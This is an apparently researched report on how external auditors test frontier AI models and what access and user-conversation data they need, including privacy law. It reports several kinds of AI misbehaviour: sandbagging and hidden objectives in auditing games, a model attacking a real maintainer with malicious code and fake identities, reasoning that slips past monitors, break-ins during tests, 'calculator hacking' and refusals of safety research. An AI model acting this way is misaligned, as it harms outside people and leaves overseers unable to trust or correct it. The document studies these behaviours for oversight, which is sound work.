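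Evaluators can also learn a good deal without the developer's cooperation. In June 2025, METR tested six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen on its usual tasks, without the companies' involvement. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working on their own as frontier models from late 2024.

In its June 2026 progress report, METR described MirrorCode, a test in which models must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Current models could complete such tasks, even ones that would take people weeks. The finished program alone is enough to show this advanced ability.

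A helpful-only model can be enough to answer questions about misuse. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure if the novice got past its refusals. Experts can question the helpful-only version and check its answers. If the guidance is accurate, access to gradients would add little. If the model makes serious errors, the auditor may need to try better prompts or fine-tuning before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

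The auditor must also check that the helpful-only version is as capable as the released model, for example by giving both the same harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse at ordinary chemistry, its failures at dangerous chemistry are weaker evidence about the released model.

Sometimes the developer has already accepted that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treats GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. An auditor would gain little by requesting sensitive access to confirm this, but would have a stronger case for requesting it to learn whether the models had reached the next threshold or whether the safeguards were good enough.

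### When time and skill matter more than access

In September 2024, METR tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities because small improvements to the scaffold had raised their scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. An evaluator cannot treat the current score as a limit if a few more days of work might produce another large increase.

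More access can make a short evaluation worse. An auditor who has one week with activations, fine-tuning tools and thousands of internal documents may spend it working out how to use them. An experienced team with a helpful-only model and two months might well learn more.

More time can't replace every kind of access. Three more weeks would have helped METR build a better scaffold for o3, but METR would still have had only the model's outputs to check for sandbagging.

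### Whether a model speeds up AI research

Some capability questions are about the developer as much as the model. If AI greatly accelerates a company's own research, more dangerous models may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Tests can show that a model writes good code, but not how much faster the company works as a result.

Anthropic based its case that the risk was low partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the case in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed it, and questions that were not specific enough. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Access to the model's weights would not have fixed these problems with the survey.

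METR has since proposed analysing how much AI accelerates progress inside a developer, and in October 2026 it published an independent assessment of this kind about Anthropic. Earlier, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it gathered information from several companies on how they used AI agents internally. The report calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors.

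Survey answers and work records can be personal data about employees, so data minimization applies more directly to these questions than to most capability tests. A large survey with the names removed could be easier to justify than a survey too small to answer the question, as with the log of employees' sessions.

### Which questions need which access

A high score may be enough to answer an auditor's question, but a low score gives the auditor a reason to request more access. That request should depend on which explanations for the low score remain plausible.

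| Capability question | Access likely to be enough | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do a particular dangerous task? | Black-box, if it succeeds | Cheating, or a task that does not resemble the real danger |
| What could someone do after getting past its refusals? | Black-box access to a helpful-only version | Poor elicitation, or a helpful-only version that is less capable |
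| Did the auditor's own setup cause the low score? | Transcripts, the developer's results and settings, and time | Selective disclosure by the developer |
| Could someone with the weights recover a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning, which can take place on the developer's servers | Too little skill or computing power, or training that teaches something new |
| Is the model deliberately underperforming? | Raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and information about its training | Written reasoning that omits the real cause, or no correct answers to train with |
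| Does the model speed up the developer's research? | Company records, surveys and interviews | Unreliable estimates by employees |

Auditors can usually investigate all of these questions without personal data, except the one about the developer's research. They are looking for the most a model can do, so they can write the hardest tasks themselves and don't need a representative sample of users' conversations.

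## What each level of access shows about misalignment

An auditor testing for misalignment wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and why. UK AISI calls this a "significantly harder scientific problem" than capability testing, because the evaluator must find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance.

A model's reasons for an action matter because the same action can have different causes. A model that deletes a log file may have misread its instructions, taken a shortcut to finish its task, or tried to hide something from its developer, and only the last of these would point to scheming.

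More testing does not overcome evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share r of the rest. The auditor will see misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a)r. If a is 90 per cent and r is 10 per cent, the auditor will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests. A much better model that recognizes no tests and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time would produce the same rate. With another million tests, the auditor could measure that rate more precisely but still could not tell the two models apart.

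A refusal also gives the auditor little evidence of whether the model would have done the work honestly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research.

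### Audit games with a known answer

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the method failed. Researchers address this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, at least when other people put it there. But the game had no models without hidden objectives,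 so it did not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors did much worse. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AISI, split into one group that prepared five models and another of three or four auditors who had to say which were sandbagging. In a practice game with simple models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, though the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models.

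The final game used five harder models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged the three that were not. Coin tosses would get no more than one right about 19 per cent of the time, so this is not firm evidence that the auditors did worse than chance, but they clearly had no reliable method.

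The auditors had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts, in which the innocent models' usual behavior looked suspicious. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms about the innocent models, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust.

In a further phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, since fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability anyway, but the result is much less informative about whether the model was hiding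 that ability.

The game may have been harder than real audits in one respect, because the researchers trained the models directly to underperform, leaving no written reasoning in which a model decided to do so. But Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. With ten models and one team of auditors, they could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

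### Black-box tools that did better than white-box ones

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. They trained each of 14 behaviours into a published model, Llama 3.3 70B, using four combinations of training methods, to produce 56 models. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models seldom disclosed their behaviours when asked.

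The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which was true.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the developer must allow | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts, including system prompts | 35.5 per cent |
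| Text completion, with a helper model | Raw text outside the chat format | 58.0 per cent |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with a helper model | Control over the chat format | 53.2 per cent |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | Control over the chat format | 51.6 per cent |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Prompts | 30.9 per cent |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Changes to activations | 22.3 per cent |

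The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use. Without the helper model, the three most successful tools did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35 per cent. The gain therefore came from the auditor's own software combined with control over the format of the conversation, which public chat products generally do not offer. A developer that offers "black-box access" through its ordinary product would be withholding the control that the most successful tools used, although granting it would reveal nothing about the weights or activations.

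White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results varied widely between cases. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. Making the model write the user's messages did help, because it generated messages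 from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Sometimes a tool found the evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering often misled the agent because steered models admitted to faults they did not have.

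Activations may still be useful to auditors despite these results. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model. But anyone who asks for white-box access on the grounds that it always reveals more has to explain these results. A strict necessity test would require the request to name a tool and give some evidence that it works for the question at hand.

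### Written reasoning and the awareness of being tested

Auditors of current frontier models can use the model's written reasoning as evidence, which was largely unavailable in these games. METR relied on it to judge that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. This reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

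If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, auditors will have a stronger case for seeing their activations. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wants developers to improve and use monitors that read activations directly. But the team considers its tools for translating internal activity into text useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, and it has little reason to understate how good they are, since it builds them. For now, an auditor would be worse off giving up written reasoning in exchange for activations.

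Activations may be more useful for dealing with evaluation awareness, which is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to have steerable versions of models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering of this kind worked better than complicated methods. However, honesty steering in AuditBench produced false confessions, and suppressing a model's awareness of a test could similarly produce misbehaviour that the unaltered model would never show. An auditor would need to check whether steering in an unrelated direction had the same effect.

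### What the records of the Mythos 5 incident established

In July 2026, a model misbehaved towards real people during a test, giving investigators an unusual chance to study misalignment outside an invented scenario. UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

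The records showed that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Neither organization found any resulting harm.

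A network alert led to this discovery, rather than a test for misalignment. The transcripts then showed what the model had done, step by step, and suggested some causes. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. However, it sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

UK AISI most wanted to know whether Mythos 5 really believed that the people it was targeting were simulated, but the transcripts were not enough to determine this. The model had called them "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This might have been an honest mistake, or the model might have adopted the idea because it allowed the attack to continue. In August, UK AISI said it could not be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

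### Replays and questions

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with changes (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, software periodically summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They also removed words such as "persona" that would have misled the model. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing reached the internet.

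Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay observed, including the 25 with all 16 additions. If those 25 replays were independent, the true rate is very likely above about 89 per cent, since a lower rate would produce 25 attacks in a row less than one time in 20. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. These counts include replays in which the model prepared an attack but did not send malicious code.

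The replays make it unlikely that Mythos 5 was making an honest mistake due to missing information. It attacked just as often when told that the maintainer was real, although an explicit prohibition usually stopped it.

The researchers also stopped Mythos 5 at the same point and asked it directly about the situation. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could reach the right judgement from the summary, but it acted as if it had not. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour.

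The size of the measured gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. An auditor who asked only one question would have gotten a neater but less accurate result.

The evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 knowingly harmed someone. A question about harm draws the model's attention to harm, which the task may not have done, so its answer shows what it can work out when asked but not necessarily what it was considering during the task. Among the models that attacked, written reasoning mentioned possible harm in 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, so many attacks went ahead without any written mention of it.

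The model's explanations reveal more. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 12 per cent, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the actual year. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

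Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. This reading seems reasonable, with some reservations. Most of the arguments come from answers to questions rather than from reasoning during the attack, which the researchers had only preliminarily examined. They also used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under study, to classify all the responses.

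Motivated reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An auditor who reads such reasoning needs an independent record of the facts to check it against.

For the replays, the researchers needed the complete transcripts, the model's unsummarized reasoning, a version without cyber classifiers and the ability to restart the model from an edited summary. They did not need access to activations or gradients. The replays let them test which information affected the model's behaviour, but not establish how the model came to behave this way. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but say that testing this would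 require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The transcripts also contained information about people who had no part in the test. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each organization could analyse the full versions, while a larger group could see redacted copies. All the published results are based on the full versions. The main question was whether the model had good evidence that the maintainer was real, so the details that identified the maintainer were part of the evidence.

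### The same behaviour in 100 invented scenarios

Replaying one incident gives little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
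|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles | Under 10 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | Out of scope or harmful | 89 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles | Under 10 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | Out of scope or harmful | 24 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10 per cent |
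| Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles | Under 10 per cent |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had equally good outcomes, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped on the grounds that an attack was wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped on the grounds that the attack was unlikely to work, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. An auditor who saw only the outputs would probably have missed this difference.

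GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so it is unclear whether it would be more careful with real people. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays because of this awareness. They still recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour seriously when a model says its surroundings are simulated, since models also say this when it is false. OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic.

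The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

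Suppose Mythos 5.1 is as likely to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it does not notice a test. Under the formula at the beginning of this section, it would have to notice the test in 99.5 per cent of runs for its rate to fall from 60 to 0.3 per cent. If it noticed in only 90 per cent, its rate would still be 6 per cent. Awareness could therefore account for the whole improvement only if it was almost universal. That is possible, and reading the model's reasoning would not rule it out, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Access to activations could help answer this question, if the tools are good enough.

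### How an evaluator's request uncovered another incident

Investigators can only study the records that somebody has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company found three of them in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the company had missed. It discovered these in August only because it was assembling material for METR.

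Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No outsider could have read that much material, and a request limited to the original 141,000 transcripts would have missed the fourth incident. UK AISI ran a smaller search of its own past tests and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

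These searches mostly covered tests, training environments and internal logs. The scale of Anthropic's searches shows that a developer can examine a huge number of records automatically and share only a small part of them. But the recipient has to trust the developer's search, and Anthropic's first search failed without anyone noticing for weeks.

### METR's reviews of sabotage risk reports

An auditor can also examine a developer's argument instead of its model. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In a sabotage risk report, it explains why it believes this risk is low for a particular model. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of the first such report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

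METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, illustrates what private records contributed. METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities.

The five passages made little difference to METR's conclusions. Anthropic had withheld four from the public to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would harm the company somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much more. The answers to METR's questions affected its conclusions more. After one answer explained why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models, METR withdrew an objection.

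Another answer was about a scan of Anthropic's training environments for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, but that staff had checked those by hand, which removed most of its concern. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected faults.

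An auditor who had the unredacted report but could not ask about it would therefore have missed the most useful evidence. However, METR could hardly have asked about the scan without a document that mentioned it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected models to recognize many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. The company's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Access to more records could not have resolved METR's uncertainty, because Anthropic had not done the necessary experiments.

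Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May for its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both reviews lets readers see which criticisms Anthropic addressed only after METR raised them.

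METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers who cannot see the redacted evidence still learn whether it matters to those conclusions.

Such reviews still depend on someone asking for them. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

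METR also based its agreement about Opus 4.6 on the model's public use, in addition to tests and company documents. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

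## User conversations and training data as audit evidence

To check independently that the public has used a model without a major incident, an auditor would need records of what users asked and what the model did. Many of these records and some of the text used to train the model are personal data, so privacy law applies to them directly.

### Why auditors want real conversations

People who write tests can include only the situations they think of. Real conversations also contain misuse attempts that got past the safety filters, incidents nobody reported and failures nobody expected. They show how often each problem occurs, and a model tested on them has fewer reasons to suspect that it is being tested.

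Nobody can read every ChatGPT conversation, so OpenAI has AI models search past ones for signs that a user was becoming unhappy, then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's written rules for its models. But this method will tend to miss deception that the user never noticed, as well as cases where users wanted dangerous help, got it and left satisfied.

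### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI also uses old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The Longterm Wiki dates the company's first "production evaluations" to December 2025. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes the basic method, in which OpenAI removes the original model's answer from a conversation and has a newer model write another.

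In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed this into a forecast. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and let the new model answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of answers showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast, which the researchers could compare with real conversations after release.

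The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and the researchers published only overall rates.

The models showed far fewer signs of evaluation awareness in real conversations than in artificial tests:

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Artificial tests | Real conversations |
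|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classified the exchange as a test | 98.9 to 100 per cent | 5.38 per cent |
| The model's reasoning considered how it was being overseen | 0.84 to 76 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2 to 26.8 per cent, in alignment tests only | 0.018 per cent |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The separate copy would therefore have classified at most about 14 per cent of the replays as tests. Even if a model behaved well whenever it could have recognized a test, replays would still reveal most of its misbehaviour.

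The forecasts were useful but uneven. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For types of forbidden content, they were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

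The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product. A larger sample would not have corrected it, so an auditor who requested one would have exposed more users' conversations for little benefit.

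Replays are harder when a model works with files and other programs, because its next step depends on what those programs return. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees and had another model imitate the programs' responses. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the wrong one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. An outside auditor would need much more than the conversations to produce equally realistic replays.

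### Rare events and missing users

Random samples of conversations miss very rare failures, just as test queries do. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, an auditor would need to sample about 30 million conversations, nearly all of them irrelevant.

The sample also excluded people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improvement, conversations in ChatGPT's temporary mode, business customers, and software that connects to the model through an API. For technical reasons, it excluded conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy, but someone planning a crime can change a setting or use the temporary mode to avoid being sampled. The sample may therefore be good evidence of how ChatGPT treats ordinary users but poor evidence of how criminals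 use it.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Auditors can do some of this work without private data. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

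An auditor who only needs a rough idea of which failures are common would therefore struggle to show that private conversations are necessary. An auditor who needs to compare similar models has a stronger case, since predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct only 63.9 per cent of the time. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat only as a substitute for ChatGPT conversations, so they do not know how well it would work for other companies' models or for coding agents.

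Outside auditors usually cannot see a model's raw chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could have been due to chance. WildChat has its own privacy problem, because users who agreed to publish their own words could not consent on behalf of the friends or colleagues they described.

### Retention and sensitive content

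An auditor can read only what the company has kept. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they allowed it to use the conversations for training, and normally for 30 days if they did not. It could keep conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. An auditor who arrived three years after a flagged conversation might be able to see its score but not the conversation itself.

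At that time, OpenAI generally kept business customers' API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and had zero-retention agreements with some customers. Such agreements protect hospitals' and law firms' secrets but leave auditors almost nothing to examine. Storage limitation also prevents a company from keeping every conversation in case an auditor asks. An auditor who knows it will need conversations from a certain month could arrange for the company to set aside a sample before deleting the rest.

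Sensitive content is a further obstacle. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about people's health, political opinions, religion or sex lives unless an exception applies. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European privacy regulators, cites a CJEU ruling that when sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and cannot be separated, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

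If one conversation in 1,000 reveals a user's illness, a random sample of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such conversation. The auditor would need a legal exception, or the developer would have to filter the sample first. Filtering might also remove evidence the auditor needs, for example to check whether the model gave dangerous medical advice.

When a company relies on its own or someone else's "legitimate interest" to process personal data, regulators also consider whether users could reasonably expect that use. Someone who types a question about depression into a chatbot may know that the company's software will process it, but may not expect an outside researcher to read it.

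### How Clio summarizes conversations

Aggregate analysis can answer some questions without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in *Clio* (2024), uses Claude to find patterns in millions of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details.
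2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. A model summarizes each cluster, and the system discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1, if it contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, if it contains only general details.

The original system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Anthropic used Clio to report the most common uses of Claude, led by coding, and how use differed between speakers of different languages. The company also used it to find a network of accounts generating spam, which would have been hard to see in any single conversation.

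The rule that protects individuals also hides rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 involves an attempt to make a weapon, a million conversations will contain about ten, and Clio would discard a cluster that small. It could also discard a cluster of 50 if they all came from one user. Clio may also group dangerous conversations with harmless ones, since a carefully worded question about a pathogen can look like biology homework. A developer looking for a particular danger would do better to search every conversation for it, as Anthropic did with its own test transcripts.

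Clio's summaries may not be anonymous either. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from the results of such systems. An auditor who receives only summaries still has to consider what they reveal, and cannot check them against the original conversations.

### The ChatGPT logs in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A copyright lawsuit has produced the most prominent dispute over how many conversations outsiders may see. The New York Times and other news organizations accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their articles without permission and of reproducing some of them in its answers. They wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. Law360 reports that in June 2025, federal judge Sidney Stein required OpenAI to keep preserving these logs, despite the company's concerns about users' privacy.

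The news organizations requested 120 million logs in July and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. That article gives the sample as 0.5 per cent of the preserved conversations, which would imply a total of four billion. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the total in the tens of billions, which would make the share smaller.

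OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but did not want to hand over all of it. It proposed to search the logs for conversations involving the plaintiffs' works and produce only those. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November. OpenAI (2025) filed an objection on 24 November. Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, finding that OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

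Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he considered users adequately protected by the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. He also noted that users had voluntarily given OpenAI their messages and that nobody disputed the company's ownership of the logs.

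The judges wanted the full sample because logs without reproductions "may still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense", in Wang's words, quoted in aggregoctt's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Fair use is an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Stein added that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring a judge to choose the option least burdensome for users' privacy.

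The CJEU's ruling on the Swedish staff register requires judges to consider less intrusive evidence. A European court would therefore have had to ask whether the search results were enough. It might still have ordered the full sample, because the search results could not show what else people used ChatGPT for, and the plaintiffs could not have checked whether the search had missed anything.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 88 million more output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was introduced would be weaker evidence of how ChatGPT behaved before it.

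### How a safety audit differs

The case shows that a company can remove identifying details from 20 million conversations and that a court can control their use. It is a weaker precedent for a safety audit, partly because the news organizations could compare ChatGPT's answers with their own articles, while an auditor looking for new kinds of misuse has no such reference.

The plaintiffs also wanted to learn about fairly common uses of ChatGPT, and 20 million logs are more than enough for that. A sample of that size would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations.

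Removing identifying details from conversations probably does little harm to a copyright plaintiff's case, since a user's name rarely affects whether ChatGPT copied an article. It can hinder a safety auditor much more. If someone divided a dangerous project into ten conversations that each look harmless, the auditor could not connect them after OpenAI had removed the account identifiers. Replacing each identifier with a code would preserve the connection, but linking ten conversations by the same person also makes that person easier to recognize.

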